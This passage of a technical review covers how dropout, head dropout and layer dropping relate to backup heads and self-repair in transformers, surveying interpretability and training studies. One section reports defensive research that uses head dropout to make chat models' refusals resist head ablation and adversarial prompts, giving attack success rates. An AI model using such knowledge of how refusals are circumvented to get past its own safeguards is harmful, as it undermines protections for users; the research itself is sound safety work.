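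*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) tests BPE-dropout, which varies the model's input by randomly changing how the tokenizer splits words, so the same sentence becomes different tokens on different passes. In models with 45 million parameters, a BPE-dropout rate of 0.05 raised the loss by 0.021 bits per byte after one pass and by 0.010 after four, but lowered it by 0.022 after eight and by 0.154 after sixteen. Switching BPE-dropout off for the last fifth of training helped at up to four passes but hurt at sixteen.

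*Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) applies dropout to tokens when a model trains repeatedly on scarce text from a specialised field. It chooses which tokens to drop partly by how uncertain the model's predictions are. Despite their names, both methods vary the model's input without switching off any part of the network. They don't directly encourage the model to keep a spare unit or head.

### Dropout in post-training

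Ordinary dropout has a clearer role in post-training, where a pretrained model learns particular skills or subjects from a much smaller dataset. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model retains what it learns at this stage after further training for another purpose.

Their main experiments used models with 135 million parameters. They pretrained these on about 10 billion tokens, mostly general web text, and then post-trained them on about 300 million tokens of either music-related text or instructions with answers. They repeated this data until the loss on held-out text stopped improving, up to 2 billion tokens, or nearly seven passes. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on 200 million tokens of a different kind, such as chemistry text, and measured how much of the earlier learning remained.

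In some runs, the researchers used dropout during post-training at rates of 0.02 and 0.05. For a given loss on the new task, these models could retain more of what they had learned in post-training. Dropout helped both with ordinary pretraining and when the researchers had mixed some of the post-training data into pretraining, which itself improved retention. It also helped in a smaller set of runs with 1-billion-parameter models. These comparisons take the best results from many runs, so trying two dropout rates may have given dropout a slight advantage over a baseline with only one.

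At 1 billion parameters, dropout also had a drawback, as many models trained with it became worse at predicting general web text after the final stage. Feng and colleagues attribute this to not tuning the dropout rate enough. At 135 million parameters, however, adding dropout to mixed pretraining also improved retention of general text.

They suggest that dropout may produce more distributed representations, but, like Liu and colleagues, they did not look for copies. In both studies, something learned with dropout was harder to change by altering the weights. This makes it harder for a developer to correct a wrong fact, but it also helps protect a skill from later training. Neither experiment shows whether dropout gives a model heads that can do one another's work if one is removed, because both tested changes to the weights rather than the loss of a head. Fine-tuning can alter every copy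 of a skill at once, whereas ablating one head leaves the other copies intact.

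## Are backup heads a product of dropout?

The idea that dropout gives language models spare heads came from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2-small. When the researchers ablated the heads that supplied the answer in a simple language task, the model still gave the right answer because other heads contributed more. The researchers guessed that dropout was the cause. Later work found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. Whether dropout makes the compensation stronger is still unknown.

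### Eight backups in GPT-2-small

The task was the one from the earlier example, in which Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone and the model has to name the recipient. The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. One way to find it is to list the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that does roughly this. In its last step, three Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

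The researchers measured the model's preference with logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before softmax turns them into probabilities. The logit difference is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, it averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Movers by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name was right but kept the information that a name should come next. Ablating all three heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%. The researchers then looked for heads that now affected the output directly. Eight had an effect above 2%, a cut-off the researchers describe as arbitrary, and didn't already belong to another group. They named these eight Backup Name Mover Heads.

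In the intact model, the eight heads behaved quite differently from one another, so they were not simply idle copies of a Name Mover. Four resembled Name Movers, and two attended equally to both names and copied both. One attended more to the first "John" and copied that. The last attended to the second "John", but the paper's main text describes it as copying the name, while the appendix describes it as writing against the name.

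Two of the eight backup heads are also in the same layer as two of the Name Movers, and in an earlier layer than the third. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so the ablation can't have changed these two heads' outputs. If their effect on the answer grew, the change must have come from later parts of the model.

Some of the compensation came from two Negative Name Mover Heads outside this group, which lower the score of the correct name in the intact model. After the ablation, one lowered it less and the other raised it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on this task to these two heads. The Name Movers' output makes the negative heads attend more to the name and the backup heads attend less to it. Ablating the Name Movers removes both effects, so the negative heads suppress the name less and the backup heads copy it more.

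### Why dropout seemed a likely cause

Wang and colleagues reasoned that dropout trains a model to work even when some of its parts fail. Dropout on attention weights could train it to compensate for Name Movers in particular, because they give an average of 59% of their attention to the correct name. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the usual assumption for GPT-2, each Name Mover would lose its connection to that name in one training step out of ten. A later head that copied the name only when the Name Movers had not would then lower the loss.

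However, all three Name Movers would lose the connection together only once in a thousand steps. Dropout therefore creates much less pressure to compensate for this experiment's ablation than for the loss of a single head. Wang and colleagues also doubted that training would select for perfectly redundant parts. They thought redundancy was more likely within a narrow task, since heads that overlap on one kind of sentence may do different work on other text.

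### Compensation in a model without dropout

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter language model that Google DeepMind had trained without any form of dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. In each test, they ablated one layer by replacing its output with the output it had produced on a different prompt.

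They compared two ways to measure a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one might expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers.

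The reason was that later layers compensated. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. The model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, also compensated. Some late MLP layers normally lower the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. When the researchers ablated attention layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLP layers, not from other heads.

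McGrath and colleagues' result disproves the claim that self-repair requires dropout. They say it disproves the dropout hypothesis, but they ablated whole layers, so the result doesn't show that the model had individual backup heads like those in GPT-2-small. They also had no comparison version trained with dropout, which might have restored more or less than 70% of the lost logit.

### Measuring the repair of single heads

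Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and that ablation reduces this to about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the model have made up 60% of the loss.

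Rushing and Nanda ablated heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data and found self-repair for many of them. They found the same in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama, mostly in later layers. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes ablating a head even raised the logit of the correct token.

Pythia was apparently trained with a dropout rate of 0. If so, self-repair of single heads also occurs in models trained without dropout. We can't tell from these results whether dropout increased self-repair in GPT-2, because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and architecture.

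Some of the measured repair involves no other head at all. Before computing logits, these models normalise the residual stream, in GPT-2 and Pythia with an operation called LayerNorm. It divides the stream by a number *S* proportional to its length. If a head writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, ablating it makes the stream shorter. The divisor falls to *S*′, and everything that remains is scaled up:

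$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

For example, if the logit is 15, the ratio *S*/*S*′ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect is 0.5, the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. Self-repair is then 0.29, almost the same as in the previous example, although no other component has changed its output.

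Rushing and Nanda examined one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. They put LayerNorm's overall share at about 30% but treat the figure as a rough indication. The paper describes it once as a share of the head's direct effect and once as a share of self-repair.

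Individual neurons in MLP layers account for another part of the measured self-repair. Suppose that a head adds 1 to the correct token's logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair, although the neuron didn't take over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

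### Opposition that exists before any ablation

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that apparent compensation generally works like this last example. In this account, the components that seem to respond to damage already oppose the ablated part in the intact model, and ablation releases that opposition.

The researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. The statements came in pairs that differed in one detail, which made one true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers adjusted the signal of these core neurons by a dose λ instead of simply removing them. At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal values, and at λ = −1 they have the values from the opposite statement. At λ = 0 they are halfway between, so they no longer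 distinguish true from false.

The contribution of a later component *r* to the correct verdict then roughly follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The slope γ describes how the component responds to the core, and "own" is its contribution when the core is neutral. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if its slope is negative and a relay if its slope is positive. They tested 81 components, mostly single neurons, and found a reliable slope in 68. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Relays lose influence together with the core, so they can't compensate for it. The straight line is an approximation, since a slightly curved line predicted new doses better.

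A neuron in Gemma-2-9B shows how a counterweight works. On true statements, its fitted values are −0.33 for "own" and −0.73 for the slope, so it contributes −1.06 in the intact model and −0.33 when the core is neutral. Neutralising the core raises the neuron's contribution by 0.73, but its output still counts against the correct verdict, and it has not taken over the core's function.

The dose scale may also explain why self-repair looks irregular. Setting a component to zero or to its average gives a different dose on each prompt. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced one of GPT-2-small's Name Movers with its average, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of sentence pairs. Later components could then respond very differently across prompts, even if each followed a simple rule.

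In GPT-2-small, the researchers varied the signal from two Name Movers and measured the responses of ten heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a Negative Name Mover, and the next steepest was −0.13. Six of the eight original backup heads are in these layers. Four responded, but the other two did not respond measurably, even though both resemble Name Movers. With a different reference point for the measurements, all ten heads responded, so the results for the weaker heads depend on the method.

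### Telling backups from counterweights

A negative slope doesn't rule out that a head is a backup. Consider two invented components with the same slope.

| Component | Own | Slope | Contribution with the core intact | Contribution with the core neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Backup | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

Both raise the output by 0.7 when the core's signal disappears, but only the backup then supplies anything useful. Ahmad and colleagues have evidence that a component can compensate for damage without responding to it in any special way. Their evidence doesn't show whether the component can do the work of the part it compensates for.

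The two-head test with heads A and B can lead to the same mistake. Suppose A adds 1 to the right answer's score and B subtracts 70% of whatever A adds. Removing A lowers the score by 0.3, removing B raises it by 0.7, and removing both lowers it by 0.3. The joint drop exceeds the sum of the single drops by 0.3 − (0.3 − 0.7) = 0.7, so the test indicates redundancy even though B can't replace A. To check whether B can replace A, we have to measure how much removing B lowers the score once A is gone. The drop is zero for the suppressor, compared with 1.9 for the interchangeable heads in the original example.

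Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues developed, makes a similar comparison. For a set *S* of main heads and another head *u*, the score is

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ after } S) - \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ alone})$$

where 𝓔 is the size of the change in the model's output. A backup gets a positive score because it matters more once the main heads are gone. A pure suppressor gets a negative score because it has nothing left to suppress. Since the score ignores whether a change helps or harms the right answer, it should be combined with a check of performance.

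On GPT-2-small, this method identified the documented backups with a score of 0.941, on the earlier scale where 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. The result depended on which heads the researchers removed first, and the score was only 0.40 when they chose sets of three other heads whose loss did similar damage. Holding the normalisation fixed raised the original score to 0.983, so LayerNorm rescaling does not explain the result.

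The backups also passed the performance check. Ablating the three Name Movers alone reduced the logit difference by only 0.28, but ablating the backups as well reduced it by 1.9 times the sum of all eleven heads' individual effects. As a group, the backups can therefore do part of the Name Movers' work, so GPT-2-small has real redundancy on this task. However, the backups were already contributing 0.57 directly in the intact model, and this rose to 1.68 after the Name Movers were ablated. When Gong and colleagues ablated the Name Movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

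The method is less precise outside this well-studied example. In 11 of 12 further tests, which covered four groups of heads, the scores agreed with a separate measure of each head's share of the repair. But the average rank correlation was 0.12, so the scores only weakly indicated which heads did most of the repair.

### Causes other than dropout

Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may follow from how transformers build up an answer. According to their iterative inference hypothesis, many components each reduce the error that remains in the answer forming in the residual stream. For example, the stream might contain a signal that a name needs copying. The first head that can respond copies the name, and its output keeps later heads from copying it again. If an experimenter ablates that head, the signal remains and a later head responds to it.

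Some evidence from GPT-2-small suggests that backup heads have uses of their own and did not develop only to compensate when other heads fail. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that Name Movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names. On more varied text, backup heads sometimes copy names in the intact model too.

Rushing and Nanda regard the hypothesis as speculative, and it doesn't fit all heads. They saw little sign of self-repair for heads that attend to the previous token, or for induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. Later layers also can't easily repeat work that needs several heads to act in a fixed order.

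The structure of the training data may also matter. In ordinary text, a document's topic influences many passages, so a model can infer it from any of several places. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, argue that different heads gather evidence about the same thing as a result. If each additional piece of evidence has less effect on later layers, one head's evidence counts for more when another's is missing.

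One experiment compared identical small transformers trained on two kinds of artificial data. In the first, a hidden variable influenced each whole sequence, much as a topic does. The second had the same surface statistics but no hidden variable. Ablating single heads led to clear compensation in models trained on the first kind of data and almost none in models trained on the second. Because the models were otherwise identical, dropout can't explain the difference.

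When Rohweder and colleagues ablated whole layers in these small models, the difference was weak and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Their theory also predicts that ablating one such head won't lower the correct token's logit on average, whereas repair in real language models is usually incomplete. The data may therefore explain why heads overlap, but not how much they compensate when one is removed.

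McGrath and colleagues conjecture that "natural dropout" is the cause, which is closer to the original hypothesis. If training updates occasionally break a component, a model may learn to tolerate such failures even when trained without dropout. If this is correct, deliberate dropout would add to an existing pressure toward redundancy.

### The missing comparison

To measure dropout's contribution, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in dropout rate. No published study appears to have done this for self-repair. Proca and colleagues compared matched networks and found that dropout raised redundancy, but their networks had ten neurons per layer and no attention heads. Liu and colleagues trained matched language models with and without dropout and tested the models' performance and how easily their facts could be changed, but did not ablate heads.

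A good place to start would be one pair of those matched models, the 160-million-parameter Pythia models trained at dropout rates of 0 and 0.3. Researchers could ablate each head on the same text, hold the normalisation fixed and measure how much removing each later head then worsens the model's predictions. If the model trained at 0.3 had no more backup heads than the other, it would be hard to argue that the lower rate usually assumed for GPT-2 had produced GPT-2's backup heads. If it had more, the next step would be to test lower rates.

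A full experiment would train several models at each dropout rate, because chance differences between runs could be as large as the effect of dropout. Models at different rates should start with the same weights and see the same data in the same order. The *Pythia* (2023) suite would make this easier because its developers released the random starting weights. The experiment should also compare checkpoints with equal loss. Liu and colleagues found that dropout made models worse at predicting text, and a less capable model may have fewer backups simply because its main heads are less developed.

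Another useful experiment would apply dropout to attention weights in some models and to layer outputs in others. If heads learn to compensate for lost connections, dropout on attention weights should produce more backups, especially for heads that focus on one token. Dropout on layer outputs could only favour backups in a different layer from the original head.

Researchers could retrain GPT-2-small with and without dropout and repeat the ablation of the Name Movers. They would have to identify the Name Movers again in each model, since different heads may do the same work. If the logit difference again fell by about 5% in both groups, dropout would have had little effect on the original result. If it fell much further in the models trained without dropout, Wang and colleagues would have been right about GPT-2-small, even though other models can repair themselves without dropout.

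## What changes when whole heads are dropped during training?

Several methods from 2020 drop whole attention heads during training. Ordinary dropout almost never does this, so it affects heads only indirectly. The 2020 methods usually improve accuracy slightly, and the trained model depends less on its most important heads. It is less clear what the other heads do instead. In one speech recognition model, their attention patterns became more alike, but no published study appears to have tested whether such heads can replace one another.

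### How DropHead works

In DropHead, Zhou and colleagues draw a random mask for each attention layer, with one entry *ξ*ᵢ per head. An entry of 0 removes the head's output at every token position, and an entry of 1 keeps it. The method then scales up the layer's output to make up for the missing heads:

$$\text{output} = \frac{H}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\xi_i\,a_i, \qquad K=\sum_{i=1}^{H}\xi_i$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the vector that head *i* adds to the layer's sum, *H* is the number of heads and *K* is the number kept. After training, the model uses every head and needs no rescaling.

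The paper defines *p* inconsistently, as both the probability that a mask entry is 1 and the dropout rate. Under the first definition, a layer of 16 heads would keep only about three at *p* = 0.2. If *p* is the dropout rate, each head must be kept with probability 1 − *p*.

With that correction, the most likely number of heads kept out of 16 is 13, and the scaling factor is then 16/13, or about 1.23. Suppose each head adds 1 to a number that a later layer uses, so the total is 16 when no heads are dropped. The 13 remaining heads add 13, and rescaling restores the total to 16. Now suppose one head adds all 16 and the others add nothing. The total is about 19.7 if that head is kept and 0 if it is dropped. The total averages 16 in both cases, but it varies only in the second.

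For a given number of survivors, the variance of the total is

$$\frac{H(H-K)}{K}\,S^2$$

where *S*² is the variance of the contributions across the layer's heads. If all heads contribute the same amount, DropHead adds no noise at all. The fixed factor of 1/(1 − *p*) from ordinary dropout would leave some, because the number of survivors changes from step to step. DropHead's rescaling therefore gives heads in the same layer an extra reason to write the same thing. As with copies of single units, these heads don't make up for one another after training, when the model no longer rescales.

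### A dropout rate that falls and then rises

Zhou and colleagues also vary the dropout rate during training. It starts at *p*₀, falls to zero by step *W* and climbs back to *p*₀ by the last step, *T*:

$$p(t) = \begin{cases} p_0\left(1-\dfrac{t}{W}\right) & t \le W \\[2ex] p_0\,\dfrac{t-W}{T-W} & t > W \end{cases}$$

Step *W* is the end of warm-up, the opening stage of training when updates gradually get larger. The high drop rate at the start is meant to keep a few heads from becoming dominant, which Zhou and colleagues believe happens very early. The lower rate in the middle lets the model fit the data, and the high rate at the end should limit overfitting.

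If training kept the original transformer's 4,000 warm-up steps and 300,000 total steps, the early phase took up about 1% of training, or roughly one pass over the data. In the small model that Michel and colleagues pruned, all heads still mattered about equally after two passes. The early phase would then take place before any heads dominate.

On English–German translation, the V-shaped schedule scored 29.4 BLEU, a constant rate of 0.2 scored 29.2, and a rate that only rose scored 29.0. A rate that only fell scored 28.7, the same as no head dropout. The rising and V-shaped schedules have nearly the same average dropout rate and differ mainly during warm-up, so most of the 0.4-point gap between them would have to come from that phase. This is a large effect for 1% of training, and the paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between runs.

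### Gains in translation and classification

The main experiments used the big version of the original transformer, which has 16 heads per layer. Zhou and colleagues also trained a version with 32 heads per layer, each half as wide to keep the number of parameters the same.

| Training method | BLEU, 16 heads | BLEU, 32 heads |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout on attention | 28.7 | 28.4 |
| Dropout on attention weights | 28.7 | 28.5 |
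| DropHead, constant rate | 29.2 | 29.3 |
| DropHead, V-shaped schedule | 29.4 | 29.6 |

Doubling the number of heads made translation slightly worse without DropHead and slightly better with it. This fits the idea that DropHead gets more use out of heads that would otherwise contribute little. But the DropHead models were also trained with less ordinary dropout in their feed-forward layers (0.2 instead of 0.3), so the gains may not come from head dropout alone.

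DropHead helped less when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify text than when they trained a smaller transformer from scratch. Across seven datasets, the scheduled version raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points for BERT and 0.8 for the smaller model. They suggest that dominant heads had already formed during BERT's pretraining, or that BERT was already close to the best achievable accuracy.

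The second explanation, that BERT made fewer mistakes to begin with and so had less room to improve, may be enough. On average, DropHead cut BERT's errors by 10.5% and those of the model trained from scratch by 11.2%. The results therefore give little reason to think that head dropout works only if it starts before the heads have formed. Pretraining BERT with DropHead would be a better test, but Zhou and colleagues left this to later work.

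### Less dependence on the dominant head

DropHead might improve accuracy by reducing overfitting, without making the model depend more evenly on its heads. To test this, Zhou and colleagues removed heads from the trained translation models one at a time. They defined the dominant head in each layer as the one whose removal did the most damage, and averaged this damage over the layers.

A translation model has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Encoder–decoder attention lets the decoder read from the source sentence.

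| Type of attention | BLEU lost, no DropHead | BLEU lost, scheduled DropHead |
|---|---|---|
| Within the encoder | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Encoder–decoder | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Within the decoder | 0.32 | 0.25 |

In models with 32 heads per layer, the loss for encoder–decoder attention fell further, from 0.92 to 0.54.

These models depend less on any one head, but the test doesn't show whether the other heads copy the dominant head or do different work. Suppose that removing a head lowers BLEU by 1.05, and that a third of its work then moves to another head. Removing the original head now lowers BLEU by 0.70, and removing the other lowers it by 0.35. The same losses could also come from two heads that can partly do each other's work. The two-head test could distinguish these cases, but Zhou and colleagues did not remove heads in pairs.

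They also pruned growing numbers of heads, using the importance scores from Michel and colleagues. Models trained with DropHead could lose more heads before BLEU fell, and those trained with the schedule could lose even more. This hints that some of the heads' work overlaps, since BLEU should fall from the first head pruned if every head did an equal and separate part. But the later layers had also trained with heads missing, so they may just have learned to cope with incomplete input.

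### Do the heads become more alike?

*Stochastic Attention Head Removal* (Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar method to speech recognition and measures the similarity between heads directly. The researchers had noticed that in many heads of their trained models, each position attended almost entirely to itself, so attention did very little. Removing six such heads from a 48-head encoder and retraining it from scratch did no harm.

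Heads can be removed at random during training and all kept afterwards, without searching for the best set. On Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations, doing this with a removal probability of 0.125 reduced the share of misrecognised words from 9.0–9.1% to 8.6–8.7% across three random seeds.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the attention weights of every pair of heads in the same layer. On average, these weights were more alike in a model trained with random removal than in one trained without it. They conclude that random removal makes each head learn the most useful patterns while still letting heads add information of their own. The comparison covers only attention weights, not what the heads read or write.

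Dropping attention weights inside heads can have the same effect. In *DropAttention* (2019), heads' attention distributions became more alike as the dropout rate rose. This supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that attention dropout makes BERT's heads similar. The proposed reason is that each head spreads its attention over more tokens. Heads that all attend broadly will have similar attention distributions even if they serve different functions.

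Random removal also doesn't guarantee that every head learns something useful. In *Enhancing Monotonic Multihead Attention for Streaming ASR*, Inaguma, Mimura and Kawahara (2020) studied a system that transcribes speech as it arrives. Each head in its decoder has to find the point in the audio where the next piece of text belongs, and the system can't continue until all heads have found it. This makes it easy to count how often the heads find that point.

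Dropping heads with probability 0.5 reduced the word error rate on clear speech from 8.6% to 3.7%. But the heads found only 61% of the points they should have, compared with 67% without head dropout. Some heads in the lower decoder layers still hadn't learned to align the text with the audio. When Inaguma and colleagues removed the heads that attend to the audio from the two lowest decoder layers and retrained, the remaining heads found 99% of the points. The error rate on clear speech barely changed, at 3.9%, so head dropout had left some heads useless.

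### Dropping the most important heads

In *Alleviating the Inequality of Attention Heads for Neural Machine Translation*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2020) used a method called HeadMask to test whether dropping the dominant heads on purpose is a better way to stop a few heads from dominating. Nearly half of their model's 144 heads made almost no difference when masked. They suspected that some heads happen to get more training early on, so the model comes to rely on them and trains the others less.

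HeadMask switches off exactly 18 of the 144 heads for each batch of training examples. One version picks them at random. The other picks the heads with the highest importance, which Sun and colleagues define, following Michel and colleagues, as

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

The score for head *h* estimates how strongly the loss would respond to switching that head off. For each batch, the model first computes the loss and its gradients without updating any weights. It then masks the 18 highest-scoring heads, computes the loss again and updates the rest. The extra pass roughly doubles the computation per step.

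Random masking raised all nine translation scores by 0.27 to 0.87 BLEU and beat targeted masking on eight of them. Targeted masking slightly lowered the scores for translation to and from Vietnamese. Sun and colleagues suggest that always removing the most important heads is too harsh.

Across four language pairs, targeted masking cut the variance of head importance by 86–89%, while random masking cut it by 49–57%. Targeted masking made the heads more equal than random masking did but did not produce the best translations, so more equal heads are probably not the whole reason for the gains.

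Sun and colleagues also report that the average importance of heads fell, which they take as a sign that the model depends less on each head. The average fell for all four language pairs with random masking, but with targeted masking it fell for only two and rose slightly for the other two, even though the variance in importance fell sharply for all four. So importance can become more equal across heads without the average head becoming easier to remove.

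### Selecting heads by what they attend to

With random masks, any head in a layer may have to work without any of the others, which favours overlap. A mask that depends on the input can have the opposite effect. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) select heads in the last attention layer of an image model based on where each head attends.

Their method builds on DINOv2, in which a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network without labels. In one part of the training, the teacher receives a small region cropped from an image, while the student receives the whole image. The method keeps the student's heads that attend most to that region, sets the others to zero and rescales as in DropHead. In another part, the teacher receives the image with the region hidden, and the method keeps the student's heads that attend most to the rest of the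 image.

A head therefore trains on a region mainly when it already attends there. After training with both parts, different heads attended to different areas of the image, whereas most heads in the ordinary model concentrated on the centre. When Nozawa and colleagues used the attention maps to separate objects from the background, the overlap with the correct outlines rose from 63.7% to 67.3%. Accuracy at classifying whole images fell from 81.7% to 80.3% in a test that compares each image with its nearest neighbours. Nozawa and colleagues did not ablate heads, so it isn't known whether the model also became less able to work without them.

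A related method in *A Mixture of h-1 Heads is Better than h Heads* (2020) learns how much weight to give each subset of heads on each input, instead of dropping heads at random.

### Head dropout in newer language models

Whole-head dropout seems rare in recent language models, probably because most developers no longer use any dropout in pretraining. Even in 2021, Wu, Wu and colleagues considered DropHead and HeadMask for *UniDrop* but chose to drop whole layers instead. *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (2025) cites DropHead as a precedent when addressing a different problem, in which a model with two kinds of attention learns to use only one.

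The clearest recent use of head dropout is in fine-tuning. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found that four chat models from the Llama and Qwen families relied on relatively few heads to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned each model on its own responses to 256 such requests, dropping each head with probability 0.5. They also trained on harmless requests without head dropout to preserve the models' other abilities.

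After training with whole heads dropped, the rate of harmful answers rose much more slowly as the researchers ablated heads. The models also resisted adversarial prompts, which aim to get around a model's refusals. Before the training, four kinds of adversarial prompt produced harmful answers 38–100% of the time. Afterwards, the rate was at most 2% in three of the models and between 1% and 21% in the fourth, Qwen2. Scores on general tests changed little, and the models did not become noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests.

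Huang and colleagues compared these models only with the originals, not with models that had the same fine-tuning without head dropout. Ten passes over examples of how to answer harmful requests might have improved the models' resistance on their own. The experiment shows that the whole procedure works, but not how much of the improvement comes from dropping heads.

### Noisy and unfamiliar inputs

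No published study appears to have tested DropHead or HeadMask on noisy or shifted inputs, such as misspelled text or text from an unfamiliar field. *AttentionDrop* (2025) includes tests on adversarial inputs, but its method changes attention scores inside heads instead of dropping whole heads.

Zhang and colleagues' speech models provide some indirect evidence about robustness, though the researchers did not present their results as a test of it. They also tested the Switchboard models on Callhome, another set of telephone conversations, where the word error rate was about twice as high. Random head removal reduced the Callhome error rate from about 18.1% to 17.0%, a relative improvement of 6%, compared with 4% on Switchboard. However, with more training data and a separate language model to help with decoding, a removal probability of 0.1 brought no gain on Callhome.

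Tolerance of missing heads may not carry over to bad inputs. Two heads that read the same word protect the model if one head fails, but a misspelling of that word misleads both. Heads that gather evidence from different words would give better protection, but random head removal doesn't specifically encourage them to.

How well a model tolerates missing heads depends on the pattern of the losses. In *Breakdown of Autoregressive Multi-Step Reasoning Under Concentrated vs. Diffuse Attention Head Dropout*, Struniawski (2026) switched off heads in the upper half of the layers of two trained models while they solved 250 school-level maths problems. The losses were either scattered at random or concentrated in short bursts that removed 40% of the upper-half heads at once. The total number of losses was about the same in both conditions.

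| Model | Intact | Scattered losses | Bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.6% | 91.2% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.2% | 84.0% | 76.8% |

The size of the gap depends on which heads fail and when. In a smaller experiment with 100 problems and a different random pattern, Qwen did 17 points worse with bursts than with scattered losses. Llama did only 2 points worse, a difference that was not significant.

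Struniawski did not train any models with head dropout, so the results don't show whether it would help. But DropHead mostly prepares a model for losing scattered heads. With 16 heads per layer and a dropout rate of 0.2, a given layer loses at least 40% of its heads in about 3% of training steps. DropHead draws each layer's mask independently, so it would almost never remove that many heads from half the layers at once.

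## What changes when whole layers are dropped during training?

When DropHead removes one head, most of the layer stays in place, so another head in that layer can compensate. Other methods drop whole layers, including all their heads and the MLP, so only heads in other layers could compensate. Models trained this way can still work after losing half their layers, though only about as well as a much smaller model. No published study appears to have tested whether they keep working because heads in different layers can substitute for one another.

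### How a network skips a layer

The idea comes from work on image classifiers. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, studied residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to a running total, as a transformer layer does. A network of this kind can skip a block by adding nothing:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + m_l\, f_l(x_l), \qquad m_l = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p_l \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p_l \end{cases}$$

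Here *x*ₗ is the total that reaches block *l*, and *f*ₗ is what the block computes from it. If *m*ₗ is 0, the residual connection carries *x*ₗ past the block unchanged.

Stochastic depth was meant to make very deep networks easier to train, because the signal that updates the early layers weakens as it passes back through many blocks. The chance of dropping a block rose steadily from 0 at the input to 0.5 at the last block, since later blocks build on the features that early ones detect. A network with 54 blocks used about 40 of them at a time during training, which saved about a quarter of the training time. Its error on CIFAR-10 fell from 6.41% to 5.25%. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, stochastic depth did not reduce error (21.98% with it, 21.78% without).

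Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, applied layer dropping to transformers and called it LayerDrop. They wanted to train one large model from which a user could later remove layers without retraining, and they described their aim as inducing "group redundancy".

### Where a spare head has to be

Removing either of the interchangeable heads A and B raises the loss by 0.1, and removing both raises it by 2.0. If training drops each layer with probability 0.2, the expected increase in loss depends on whether the two heads are in the same layer.

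| Arrangement | Expected rise in loss |
|---|---|
| A alone, with no spare | 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.40 |
| A and B in the same layer | 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.40 |
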